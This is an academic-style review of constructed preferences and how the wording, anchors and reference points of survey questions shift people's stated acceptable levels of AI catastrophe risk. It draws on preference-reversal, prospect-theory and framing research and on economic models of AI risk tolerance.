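# Constructed preferences and the instability of stated acceptable-risk levels

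## What an acceptable-risk level is, and what it means to construct a preference

An acceptable-risk level is the highest probability of a stated harm that a person or an organisation says it would accept in return for stated benefits. Nuclear and environmental regulators have looked for such levels for decades, and researchers now ask members of the public what level they would accept for artificial intelligence (AI). But experiments since the late 1960s suggest that people often have no ready answer to such questions and work one out on the spot, from whatever values and cues are at hand. Psychologists call a preference formed this way a constructed preference. The wording of the question and the form of the answer both affect what people say.

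In *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, Noetel (2026) reported an Australian survey of 933 people on how much risk from AI they would accept. Half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe from AI in exchange for a solution to climate change and 20 more years of life. Eighty per cent would support a ten-year delay in advanced AI to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support a 50-year delay. Ninety-four per cent expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the risk of death is about 1 in 30 million per flight. Noetel compared these answers with expert forecasters' estimates of a 2% to 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and concluded that AI poses risks far beyond what the public will tolerate.

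This conclusion treats the public's answers as a limit on acceptable risk, and there is a respectable argument for doing so. Specialists may know best how likely a catastrophe is, but measurement cannot settle how large a chance of catastrophe would be worth accepting to end climate change. That depends on how much people value what they stand to gain and lose, and everyone would bear the loss. On this view, the limit is a value judgment that laypeople are entitled to make.

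Proposals for governing AI use much the same reasoning. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) defines risk tolerance as the aggregate risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems. It says that regulators should, in principle, set that tolerance through democratically legitimate processes, and that AI developers should consult the public when they set one themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a scorecard of developers' safety policies, tests for such consultation. One developer scored 0% on this test because the assessors found no evidence that it had asked the public what risk levels are acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also cites proposals for public input, for instance through panels of different interested groups. These approaches all presuppose that the public has a view about which risk levels are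 acceptable.

### Risk estimates, felt riskiness and acceptable levels

Reports on public opinion about AI tend to run together quantities that need separate treatment.

A risk estimate is a belief about how likely a harm is. The forecasters' 2% to 12% is a risk estimate, and evidence can in principle show it to be too high or too low. Felt riskiness is how threatening a hazard seems, and pollsters usually measure it as worry or concern. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 38% of American adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. These answers don't correspond to particular probabilities, since one concerned respondent may think extinction likely while another puts it at one in a thousand and still finds that alarming. An acceptable-risk level, unlike a risk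 estimate or felt riskiness, is how much risk someone would take to get something else.

The three can vary independently. Two people can agree that the chance of catastrophe is 10% and disagree on whether the benefits justify it. A person who worries less about AI than she did last year may have become more tolerant of risk, or she may have lowered her estimate of it. Noetel divides an expert risk estimate by a lay standard of safety when he writes that current AI development is 4,000 times riskier than the public expects. Limits exist to allow comparisons of that kind. But the ratio is reliable only if both numbers are, and evidence that forecasters are well calibrated doesn't make the public's number more reliable.

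### Why a level has no meaning on its own

In *Acceptable Risk*, the decision scientist Baruch Fischhoff (1994) explained why a single acceptable level of risk is attractive. Designers would have a clear target. Regulators could settle the value questions once, when they set the standard, and leave the rest to technical staff. The public could check how well the authorities protect them without learning how the technology works.

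He nevertheless thought the term "acceptable level of risk" might best be avoided. He argued that people choose between courses of action, with risks among the consequences, rather than accepting or rejecting risks in isolation. Somebody who decides to drive somewhere accepts the risk of the road as part of that trip. The same driver may take on more risk to pass a slow car if the gain seems worth it, or less by putting off the journey home until well after the bars close if waiting is little trouble. None of these levels is the driver's acceptable risk in any absolute sense. Fischhoff made the same complaint about regulation. A rule that caps the lifetime risk of death at a factory's boundary at one in a million does not distinguish a worker who chose to live by the gate for the cheap housing and short commute from a child whose parents could not afford to move when the factory arrived.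 The US Environmental Protection Agency had surveyed existing standards and found no fixed level that was acceptable in all cases. The factors it listed as relevant included the severity and reversibility of the harm, whether people run the risk voluntarily, the advantages of the activity, and the risks and advantages of the alternatives.

A little algebra shows how far the level depends on the alternatives. Suppose a person judges options by expected utility, which means adding up the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Let *B* be the value to her of a future with advanced AI and its benefits, *C* the value of a catastrophe, and *S* the value of whatever happens if she refuses. She should accept a probability *p* of catastrophe as long as

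(1 − *p*)*B* + *pC* ≥ *S*,

which makes the highest probability she can accept

*p\** = (*B* − *S*) / (*B* − *C*).

With *B* at 1, *S* at 0 and *C* at −99, her limit is 1%. Now suppose that refusing means waiting until a safer version of the technology arrives, and that she values this prospect at 0.5 instead of 0. Her limit drops to 0.5%, although she values the benefits and the catastrophe the same as before.

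The 1% question in the Australian survey, as Noetel reports it, names the benefits but not what happens if people refuse. Respondents who expected to get the benefits later anyway had good reason to refuse. Support for a ten-year delay that cuts the risk from 5% to 0.5% shows that people think the reduction is worth the wait, not that they find 0.5% acceptable. The aviation standard comes with no stated benefit, and it counts deaths per flight, a unit that is hard to apply to a single event that might kill a large part of humanity. Half of the sample refused a 1% risk, and nearly all of it wanted a standard of 1 in 30 million, which is 300,000 times stricter. Because the questions differ in these ways, a consistent person could give both answers.

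An acceptable-risk level should vary with the benefits and the alternatives. Decision researchers have documented a defect, instability, in which people's answers change systematically even though nothing relevant to the decision has changed.

### Three views of where values come from

Whether such changes are troubling depends on what one thinks people are reporting when they answer. In 1990 the psychologist Amos Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler illustrated three possibilities with a story about baseball umpires. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Tversky and Thaler suggested that values might be like body temperature, something real that people perceive and report as best they can, possibly with bias. Values might instead be like the multiplication table, which people know directly.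 Or people might commonly make up their values when asked, as the third umpire does with his calls. Tversky and Thaler thought the research favoured the third view.

Which of these views is right affects what a survey on AI can measure. If people already have an acceptable-risk level that questions measure imperfectly, as a bad thermometer measures temperature, researchers can correct for the bias or average it out over several questions. If people know their level and can recall it like the multiplication table, almost any clear question will do. If they construct it when asked, there may be no earlier number to measure, and averaging over ten wordings gives only the average of ten constructed answers.

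*Knowing What You Want* (1988), a chapter that Fischhoff wrote with the psychologists Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, describes the temperature view, or something close to it, as an article of faith among those who study values. On that view, careful questioning is a neutral tool that brings out opinions people already have. The chapter argues that when people do not know what they want, the method of questioning can strongly shape the values they express. It can add random error by confusing them, push them all in one direction by hinting at a correct response, and draw out judgments that are too extreme by suggesting that their opinions are clearer and more coherent than they are.

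Decision theory provides two tests of whether people have preferences before they are asked. Description invariance requires that equivalent descriptions of the same options yield the same preference. Someone who accepts a 1% chance of catastrophe should also accept a 99% chance of avoiding one, on the same terms. Procedure invariance requires that equivalent ways of asking yield the same preference. Someone who agrees to 1% when an interviewer proposes it should not name 0.01% when asked for her maximum. Measurements of weight pass this second test, since a pan balance and a sliding scale put two objects in the same order. If preferences fail either test, no single scale of utility can represent them, and the formula for *p\** above has no fixed inputs.

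Four terms describe how people's answers can change. A frame is the particular description through which someone learns a set of facts. A reference point is the level from which people judge an outcome or a risk as better or worse. An anchor is a number that people see before they answer and that pulls their answer towards it; the 1% in the Australian question may have been one. A response mode is the form of answer the questioner asks for, such as a choice, a rating, a price or a probability.

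### Preference reversals

The best-known violations of procedure invariance come from gambling. In 1968 Slovic and Lichtenstein noticed that when people chose between simple gambles, or rated how attractive they were, the probabilities of winning and losing mattered most. When people put a price on the same gambles, the amounts of money mattered most. The two psychologists reasoned that they should then be able to design a pair of bets such that a person would choose one and put a higher price on the other. They found the effect in several studies, one of which they ran on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, his 1995 review of this research, gives a typical pair from the casino, with chips worth 25 cents each:

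| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| P bet | 11/12 to win 12 chips | 1/12 to lose 24 chips | +9 chips |
| $ bet | 2/12 to win 79 chips | 10/12 to lose 5 chips | +9 chips |

The two bets are worth the same on average. The P bet offers a high chance of a modest win, and the $ bet offers a smaller chance of a large win. Each gambler first chose between the bets and later stated the lowest price at which they would sell each one. The choices split about evenly, but the $ bet got the higher price about 88% of the time. Among the gamblers who had chosen the P bet, 87% still put the higher price on the $ bet.

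Suppose a gambler prefers the P bet but values it at 9 chips and the $ bet at 14, to use invented prices. A dealer sells her the $ bet for 14 chips, her own valuation. He then offers to swap it for the P bet, and she accepts because she prefers that bet. He buys the P bet from her for 9 chips. She has lost 5 chips without playing either bet, and the dealer can begin again. Lichtenstein and Slovic showed that people who persisted in this pattern, as some did, would keep losing money this way.

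Economists had reason to hope that the result was an artefact. David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen criticisms and possible flaws, including the possibility that participants behaved unusually because the experimenters were psychologists. In experiments published in 1979, they added special incentives, controlled for the order of the questions, allowed participants to say they were indifferent, and had economists run the sessions, but the reversals persisted. Other economists raised the payoffs, and one put the money on a desk in front of the participants, which made reversals somewhat less frequent but did not eliminate them. Two later teams eliminated them in market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. These results limit the claim, since people can evidently learn to be consistent about bets. They are less reassuring about an AI catastrophe,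 because nobody will have repeated trials to learn from.

A reversal might mean that a person's preferences are circular, or that pricing and choosing give different results. In 1990 Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman separated the two explanations by adding a sum of cash that lay between a participant's two prices and having the participant choose between the cash and each bet. With the invented prices above, the sum might be 11 chips. If the gambler chooses 11 chips over a $ bet that she priced at 14, her price was too high by the standard of her own choices. If she prefers the $ bet to the cash and the cash to the P bet, but still prefers the P bet to the $ bet, her preferences are circular. Only 10% of the reversals were circular. The other 90% were failures of procedure invariance, and nearly two-thirds of all reversals involved an excessive price for the $ bet. Slovic adds that "overpricing"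 only describes the direction of the gap, because there is no more reason to treat choices as the true preference than prices. A survey researcher who gets one acceptable-risk level from a yes-or-no question and another from an open question faces the same problem.

The same thing happens when the choice involves people's lives rather than small bets. Tversky, Slovic and Shmuel Sattath described two highway safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When people chose between the two, 67% took the programme that saved more lives. Other groups saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally attractive. The researchers could infer from that value which programme each person would have chosen, and by this method only 4% favoured the one that saved more lives. Both methods elicit a trade-off between money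 and deaths, but a ministry would adopt opposite policies depending on which one it relied on.

Slovic concluded that when options are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, people construct their preferences as they go rather than reading them off some "master list". They might start from a convenient number and adjust it, for example, or choose the option that is best on the most important attribute. His own examples include jobs, homes, surgical treatments and the environment. A gamble with the future of humanity is less familiar than any of these, so it seems a likely case for construction, though experiments with casino chips cannot establish that. Some respondents may well be applying a principle they already hold, such as that nobody may stake other people's lives at any odds, and they would refuse however the question was worded. A single question cannot distinguish them from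 respondents who said "no" because 1% happened to sound like a lot.

That leaves open whether instability undermines the answers that laypeople give. The philosopher Douglas MacLean argued that if doctors help to construct their patients' preferences by how they inform them and present the options, the usual rationale for sharing the decision with the patient fails. Slovic, by contrast, held that quite different justifications could be equally legitimate if people had thought them through. It is also unclear whether experts avoid the problem. They very probably estimate risks better than the public does, but if their acceptable-risk levels also change with the wording of the question, letting them set the limit would only replace the public's constructed preferences with their own.

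## Theories of why the answer moves

An acceptable-risk level depends on the benefits and the alternatives, so some changes in people's answers need no psychological explanation. A theory of constructed preferences only has to explain the remaining changes.

### What a consistent person would say

The formula for *p\**, the highest probability of catastrophe that a consistent person can accept, shows the role of waiting more clearly if the status quo counts as zero. Let *B* now be her gain if advanced AI goes well, *L* the size of her loss in a catastrophe, and *W* the value to her of the best alternative to going ahead now. Going ahead is worth (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL* on average, and her limit is the *p* at which this equals *W*:

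*p\** = (*B* − *W*) / (*B* + *L*).

With *B* at 1, *L* at 99 and *W* at 0, her limit is 1%, as before. If she could wait for a safer system and values waiting at 0.9, the limit falls to 0.1%. At 0.99 it falls to 0.01%, and at 1 she should accept no risk, because waiting gives her as much as going ahead would.

Some movement in the answer is therefore reasonable, and it can be large. Two respondents whose limits differ a hundredfold may have the same hopes and fears about AI and disagree only about whether the benefits will still be available in ten years.

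### Formal models of AI

Calculations of this kind have produced risk limits ranging from almost zero to almost certainty. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much risk of human extinction a society should accept in return for faster economic growth. His answer depends on the curvature of utility, which describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. At a curvature of 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, without limit, while at 2 or more, wellbeing has an upper limit.

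In the simpler of Jones's two models, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use, and society chooses how long to run it. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about six times a year's consumption. This multiple rises as people get richer, and society should stop when it reaches ten, the ratio of the 10% growth to the 1% risk. With logarithmic utility, the multiple rises slowly enough that society should run AI for 40 years, by which time consumption has grown 55-fold and the total risk of extinction has reached 33%. With a curvature of 2, society should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%, and with a curvature of 3, it should stop at a total risk of about 2%. If the annual risk is 2%, society should not start, even with logarithmic utility.

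In the second model, there is a single, immediate risk of extinction, and Jones's limit is the same as *p\**. The loss *L* is the value of the future without AI, *B* is the value AI adds, and *W* is zero because the only alternative is continuing without AI. With a curvature of 2, Jones's assumptions make the future worth 325 units without AI and 341.7 with 10% growth. The gain is 16.7, so the limit is 16.7/341.7, or 4.9%. Infinite consumption would raise the value only to 350, which gives a limit of 7.1%.

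| Curvature of utility | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Longer lives make such a difference because the ceiling on the value of consumption does not apply to them. They also reverse the effect of putting more weight on future years. With infinite consumption and a curvature of 2, that added weight lowers the highest acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI leaves mortality unchanged, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI halves mortality. Jones does not present any of these figures as correct, and he leaves out the option of delaying AI until it is safer.

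In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) gets a far higher figure by counting only people alive today. He assumes they have 40 years left on average, and that a superintelligent AI could extend this to about 1,400 by reducing everyone's mortality to that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it then raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. In the terms used above, *B* is 1,360 years, *L* is 40 and *W* is zero. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

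The 97% depends on leaving out people who do not yet exist. Bostrom excludes them deliberately and leaves the perspective that includes them for later work. He notes that once possible future generations count, even very long delays can be best if they reduce the risk of extinction. In Jones's second model, the acceptable risk approaches zero as the discount on the future does, provided that AI does not also reduce mortality. Bostrom also argues that, among people alive now, those who are old, sick or poor have reason to want an earlier launch than those who are young and comfortable.

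The 97% also comes from comparing a launch today with no launch ever. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give the best delay when safety research reduces the danger over time. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, launching at once is still best when the initial risk is 5%, but at 20% it is better to wait about eight months. Making delay useful therefore lowers the highest risk that would justify an immediate launch from 97% to somewhere between 5% and 20%. The best delay also depends on impatience. With a 50% risk that falls by only 1% a year, people who value all future years equally should launch immediately, whereas people who discount the future at 3% a year should wait 29 years.

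Jones and Bostrom work out how much risk would be acceptable under various assumptions about value, but they do not measure what people will tolerate. The assumptions about the curvature of utility and the moral weight of people not yet born change the limit by a factor of ten or more. Ordinary respondents have no settled view on either, so someone who has to answer in half a minute will need a shortcut.

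### Reference points and decision weights

Suppose a survey asks people whether they would accept a one-in-a-million chance of an AI catastrophe in return for some large benefit. The psychological accounts differ on what would change their answers.

In prospect theory, the most influential account of risky choice, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) proposed that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, feel losses more strongly than equal gains, and give small probabilities too much weight. They suggested that this overweighting may help explain the appeal of both insurance and gambling.

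Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, estimated the size of these effects. They had 25 graduate students make repeated choices between gambles and sure sums. To accept an even chance of losing $100, the median student wanted an even chance of winning $202. The median student judged a 1% chance of losing $400, an average loss of $4, to be as bad as losing $14 for certain. In the best-fitting curves, losses counted about 2.25 times as much as gains.

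With that multiplier, the reference point alone can change an acceptable-risk level. Take *B* at 1, *L* at 99 and *W* at 0 again, where a consistent person accepts up to 1%. If her reference point is today's world, the catastrophe is a loss and counts 2.25 times, so her limit becomes 1/(1 + 2.25 × 99), or about 0.45%. If she already thinks of the benefits as hers, refusing means a loss of 1 and a catastrophe means a loss of 100. Both losses count 2.25 times, so the multiplier cancels out and her limit returns to 1%. We should therefore expect people to accept more than twice as much risk when a question presents the cures as already on their way as when it presents them as a bonus, although the outcomes are identical.

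Overweighting works through a formula that turns a stated probability into a decision weight. For losses, the median student's was

*w*(*p*) = *p*^0.69 / (*p*^0.69 + (1 − *p*)^0.69)^(1/0.69).

The formula gives a probability of 1% a weight of about 4%. It gives one in a million a weight of about 72 in a million, as if the danger were 72 times more likely. This implies that many people will refuse a one-in-a-million risk that their own values would justify, and that they will undervalue safety improvements, because a tenfold cut to one in ten million reduces the weight only fivefold. Together with loss aversion, the weighting would lower the limit of the person in the example from 1% to about 0.04%.

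These last figures extrapolate the formula far beyond the range where Tversky and Kahneman reported that it fits well, which is probabilities between 5% and 95%. One in a million is 50,000 times smaller than the bottom of that range. Some people may round a risk that small down to zero, in which case they would accept too much risk instead of too little. The effect of the reference point is the safer prediction because it does not depend on this extrapolation.

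### The form of the answer

In *Compatibility Effects in Judgment and Choice*, Slovic, Griffin and Tversky proposed a different mechanism, scale compatibility, in which people give more weight to information that comes in the same units as the answer. Translating between units takes effort and invites mistakes, and the answer's units also draw attention to information that matches them.

In one study, 77 Stanford students saw the 1986 market value in dollars and the 1987 profit rank of twelve large companies. Half of the students predicted each company's 1987 market value in dollars, and the others predicted its rank by 1987 market value. Both tasks should put the companies in the same order, but the 1986 market value carried 64% of the weight in the dollar predictions and 32% in the rank predictions. When one company in a pair had the higher 1986 market value and the other had the better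 profit rank, students who answered in dollars favoured the first company 72% of the time, compared with 39% for students who answered in ranks.

Anchoring explains only part of this, since people may start from the matching number and adjust it too little. But in a similar study about students' marks, a smaller effect remained when participants just picked the better of two students and never produced a number.

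A survey can ask for the highest probability of catastrophe that people would accept in return for 20 extra years of life, or it can fix the risk at one in a million and ask how many extra years they would want for it. Both questions are about the same trade-off, but compatibility implies that probabilities will dominate the answers to the first and years of life will dominate the answers to the second. The answers will therefore imply different rates of exchange between danger and benefit. Preference reversals between choices and prices have a similar source. Slovic and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent way to measure how compatible two scales are. The hypothesis works best where the match is obvious, as it is between one probability and another.

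### Numbers that mean little alone

People may also have no sense of how small a probability of one in a million is. The psychologist Christopher Hsee used the term evaluability for how easily people can judge a number, and argued that many numbers are hard to judge without something to compare them with. *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* (Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade, 1999) used this idea to explain a well-known result, in which people were asked what they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. One group read that 2,000 birds died each year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. Their average offers were $80, $78 and $88. Each group pictured much the same oil-soaked bird and, without seeing the other figures, could not tell whether its own was large or small.

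People treat risks of death in a similar way. Kahneman and colleagues cite a study of chlorinated drinking water in which a 600-fold increase in the risk raised the amount people would pay to reduce it by a factor of four, from $3.78 to $15.23. They acknowledge that some numbers are easy to classify. For example, anyone can see from the zeros that a death rate of 0.0004% is very low.

In everyday speech, "one in a million" describes something that hardly ever happens, so people asked about that risk on its own should find it tiny, and many should accept it. They should also give nearly the same answer for one in 100,000 or one in ten million, which sound just as tiny. Comparing the risk with another would change their answers. One in a million looks dangerous next to the risk of dying on a commercial flight, which is 30 times lower (about 1 in 30 million in Noetel's survey), and safe next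 to a forecaster's 5% chance of AI catastrophe, which is 50,000 times higher. The order in which a questionnaire presents these numbers could therefore decide whether a majority finds the risk acceptable.

Comparing cases can reverse a judgment. Kahneman and colleagues describe an experiment in which 114 people eligible for jury service set punitive damages for a business fraud, for a child's injury from a faulty safety cap, or for both. People who saw a single case gave a median of $5 million for the fraud and $2 million for the injury. Those who saw both gave $0.5 million for the fraud and $2.5 million for the injury. Kahneman and colleagues think a broader comparison generally produces more rational judgments if whoever selects it is impartial. Impartiality is hard with acceptable-risk levels. Someone who wants strict limits would naturally choose aviation as a benchmark, while someone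 who wants loose ones might choose the risk of nuclear war.

### What comes to mind first

Weber and Johnson argue in *Constructing Preferences from Memory* that people facing a choice construct their preferences by silently querying their memory in steps, usually gathering all the points on one side before turning to the other. The task affects which side comes first. Someone selling her house thinks of its good features before its faults, and a buyer may do the reverse. The order matters because recalling points on one side temporarily suppresses those on the other, so people think of less on the side they consider second.

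Surroundings also make some memories easier to recall. Weber and Johnson describe a supermarket that played French music on some days and German music on others. French wine sold better on the French days and German wine on the German days, but most customers denied that the music had affected them. Numbers can also make some memories easier to recall. In one experiment, students first said whether their selling price for a gamble would be above or below the last four digits of their Social Security number. The digits affected the prices they then named, which the students also denied.

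On this account, the answer to the one-in-a-million question depends partly on which thoughts come first. "Would you accept this risk to end climate change?" prompts people to think first of the benefit. If the question is instead "Should governments forbid AI systems that carry this risk?", people are prompted to think first of the danger and would probably tolerate the risk less. A respondent who has just read about an AI system escaping from a test may think of the danger first under either wording. Asking a question can also have a lasting effect. Weber and Johnson report that asking people once whether they intended to buy a computer raised their computer purchases by about a third over the following months. When a survey company asks the same people the same question every year, their answers may be stable partly because they have been asked before.

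### Attitudes on a borrowed scale

Kahneman and colleagues go further than the other accounts, because they doubt that people who answer such questions are reporting a preference at all. They argue that an issue first produces a feeling, positive or negative and of a certain strength. People then express this feeling on whatever scale the questioner supplies. They wrote the answer as the sum of three parts,

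*X* = *A* + *S* + *e*,

where *A* is the feeling, *S* is whatever is specific to the type of question, and *e* is error. If *A* dominates, very different questions should rank issues in much the same order. They do. Some 1,400 visitors to a San Francisco museum judged 37 public problems, mostly environmental, on one of four scales: importance, support for government action, satisfaction from contributing, and willingness to pay. The correlations between the four rankings ran from 0.76 to 0.87.

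Psychologists who study loudness sometimes give listeners a modulus, a fixed number such as 10 for a standard tone, and have them rate other tones relative to it. Without a modulus, each listener adopts a private scale, and their numbers for the same tones vary enormously. Kahneman and colleagues argue that dollar answers to public questions have no modulus either. When 899 people eligible for jury service judged 28 cases of corporate wrongdoing, differences between the cases accounted for 49% of the variation in ratings of deserved punishment but only 6% of the variation in dollar awards. After the researchers converted each person's awards into ranks, the 6% rose to 51%. The participants agreed fairly well on which companies had behaved worst, but not on how many dollars to award for a given degree of outrage.

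A maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe seems to be the same kind of answer as a dollar amount. Probabilities have an upper limit, unlike dollars, but that doesn't help people choose between very small ones, since one in a thousand, one in a million and one in a billion can all mean "hardly any". If the account carries over, someone who answers "one in a million" is saying that the matter is serious. People should then rank hazards consistently, and may well agree that AI needs stricter limits than cars, but the maximums they write in should spread over many orders of magnitude and shift towards any number mentioned in the question.

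The evidence for this account comes from hypothetical questions about public issues, which Kahneman and colleagues admit favour it. Surveys about AI risk ask the same kind of question. A ranking is not enough for policy. Noetel's comparison of expert forecasts with public standards requires the number itself, which on this account is the least informative part of the answer.

### Discovered and inherent preferences

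Some researchers think preferences are more stable than this. Charles Plott, whose experiments with David Grether had failed to eliminate preference reversals, nevertheless argued in 1996 that people have consistent preferences but need practice to discover them. He thought that people respond impulsively to an unfamiliar task at first, and that their choices become coherent with experience, feedback and real incentives. In 2008 the marketing scholar Itamar Simonson defended the idea of inherent preferences, which lie dormant until experience brings them out. These might include a lasting taste for a product that nobody has invented yet. Simonson accepted that context affects choices but thought researchers had paid too little attention to these lasting preferences.

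Plott would treat a first answer about a one-in-a-million risk as a poor guide and expect later answers to be better. Simonson's view suggests that some people will react firmly to the gamble once they understand it, even if they had never considered anything like it. The market experiments that eliminated preference reversals partly support Plott, but people can also become consistent by sticking to their first number, without discovering anything. Weber and Johnson cite experiments by Dan Ariely, Drazen Prelec and George Loewenstein in which the effect of an anchor persisted despite incentives, experience and market feedback. Researchers could test the two explanations by giving two groups different anchors and then letting both practise. The groups' answers should converge if people are discovering a preference, but may settle near each group's own anchor if they are constructing one.

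Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, take a position between the two camps, holding that people have basic values and must infer specific preferences from them using whatever cues they can find. This seems the most plausible view of acceptable risk. A woman may be firmly convinced that a few companies have no right to gamble with everyone's lives and still have no idea whether the highest acceptable risk is one in a thousand or one in a million.

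### Telling reasons, noise and instability apart

When two questions produce different acceptable-risk levels, people may be responding to reasons, answering carelessly, or showing instability. Researchers can tell these apart with three checks.

Researchers should first check whether the two questions differ in anything that bears on *B*, *L* or *W*. If a respondent's limit falls from 1% to 0.1% after she learns that waiting would preserve most of the benefits, she is responding to a reason. The direction of the change matters too, because learning that she can wait gives her no reason to accept more risk. Wording complicates this check because it can carry information. Weber and Johnson discuss work by Craig McKenzie that suggests listeners often learn different things from logically equivalent descriptions. A respondent who reads "Would you accept a 1% risk?" may reasonably infer that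 experts consider 1% realistic or tolerable. Researchers can rule out this inference by telling respondents that the number was drawn by lottery.

If nothing relevant differs, researchers should ask the same people the identical question again. Tversky and Kahneman repeated six of their gambles in separate sessions, and the correlation between a student's earlier and later valuations averaged only 0.55. Much of that variation is noise. Some people's valuations rise and others' fall, so the average for a large sample barely changes, and a bigger survey largely solves the problem.

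Stated acceptable-risk levels shift in a consistent direction when the wording of the question changes. To detect this, researchers randomly assign people to equivalent versions of a question and compare the average answers. If people who first consider one in a million name much lower limits than people who first consider one in ten, and the gap is too large to be due to chance, the difference in wording caused it. A larger sample measures the gap more precisely but does not reduce it.

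A respondent who gives the same limit in every case also needs explaining, because *p\** should rise when the benefits grow and fall when waiting becomes more attractive. She may reject every such gamble on principle, in which case her answer is consistent. But if she accepts a risk of one in a thousand as readily as one in a million because both sound tiny, she has probably not grasped the numbers.

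## Experiments that reword the question

In the standard test of description invariance, Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people and one with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Another group of 155 chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would.

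| Wording | Chose the sure option | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 72% | 28% |
| Deaths | 22% | 78% |

Saving 200 people out of 600 and losing 400 are the same outcome, so a person with a settled preference should choose the same programme under either wording. Prospect theory explains the switch by diminishing sensitivity, meaning that each further life saved adds slightly less value than the one before, and each further death slightly less pain. With the exponent of 0.88 that Tversky and Kahneman later estimated for sums of money, saving 600 people is worth (600/200)^0.88, or 2.63 times as much as saving 200. A one-in-three chance of saving all 600 is therefore worth 88% as much as the sure rescue. When the outcomes are described as deaths, the same calculation favours the gamble, because a two-in-three chance of losing 600 people feels about 95% as bad as losing 400 for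 certain.

Other psychologists doubt that people reason so numerically. According to fuzzy-trace theory, people reduce each option to its gist. They prefer "some people will be saved" to "some people or no people will be saved", but they prefer "some people or no people will die" to "some people will die". Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, concludes that no single theory explains all the results.

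Replications have confirmed the effect, at about half its original size. For *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), Klein, Ratliff and colleagues gave the disease problem to more than 6,000 people in 36 samples, 11 of them from outside the United States. They measured the effect with Cohen's *d*, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations. They found a *d* of 0.60, compared with 1.13 in the original experiment. The effect hardly differed between American and foreign samples, or between laboratory and online samples. Kühberger also estimates it at about 0.60. He cites a survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries, which found 0.61 on a similar measure, and his own 2018 meta-analysis with a colleague, which found 0.52 after correcting for unpublished results.

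The gap between the wordings is now usually 22 to 26 percentage points, compared with 50 in 1981. In more than 40 studies that stayed close to the original problem, 63% of participants took the sure option when they read about lives saved and 41% when they read about deaths. For *Accelerating Psychological Science With Metastudies* (2022), Michael DeKay and colleagues varied what was at stake (human lives, money, animals or crops), the amounts, the probabilities and the layout, and the average gap was still about 26 points.

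A gap of 24 points between randomly assigned groups means that the wording decides the choice of at least 24% of people. Some of the other 76% may also lack firm preferences, because people who switch in the unexpected direction cancel out some of those who switch in the expected one. The gap is large enough to turn a minority into a majority in a survey, but it does not show that most people would change their answers, and many would probably answer the same way under both wordings.

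The disease problem is a limited guide to how people judge risks from AI, for two reasons. Most of the experiments use probabilities of one-third and two-thirds, but *Probabilities and the Risky-Choice Framing Effect* presents evidence that the framing effect is smaller at extreme probabilities such as 1% and 99%, which questions about an AI catastrophe tend to involve. The disease problem also compares a gamble with a sure outcome that is itself a disaster, whereas people who refuse a risk from AI usually imagine that life will go on much as before. A question that described refusal as "letting millions die of diseases that AI could have cured" would be closer to the disease problem, and should make people more willing to gamble.

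The simplest way to reframe an AI risk would be to replace "a 1% chance of catastrophe" with "a 99% chance of avoiding one". Psychologists call this attribute framing and have studied it mostly with consumer products, such as minced beef described as 80% lean or 20% fat. In a meta-analysis of 25 food studies that Kühberger cites, favourable wording improved people's attitudes a good deal (a *d* of 0.82) but barely changed what they intended to do (0.05). If AI is similar, favourable wording may make people feel better about a risk without making them more willing to accept it. Health campaigners have also tried stressing either what people gain by acting or what they lose by not acting, but the choice makes very little difference (a *d* of around 0.10).

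### Halving a danger or removing half of it

In *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985) asked students whether they would take a vaccine. Half read that a disease would strike 20% of the population and that the vaccine protected half of the people who took it. The others read that two equally likely strains would each strike 10% of the population, and that the vaccine gave complete protection against one strain and none against the other. Either way, the vaccine cuts a person's risk from 20% to 10%. But 40% of the first group said they would take it, compared with 57% of the second.

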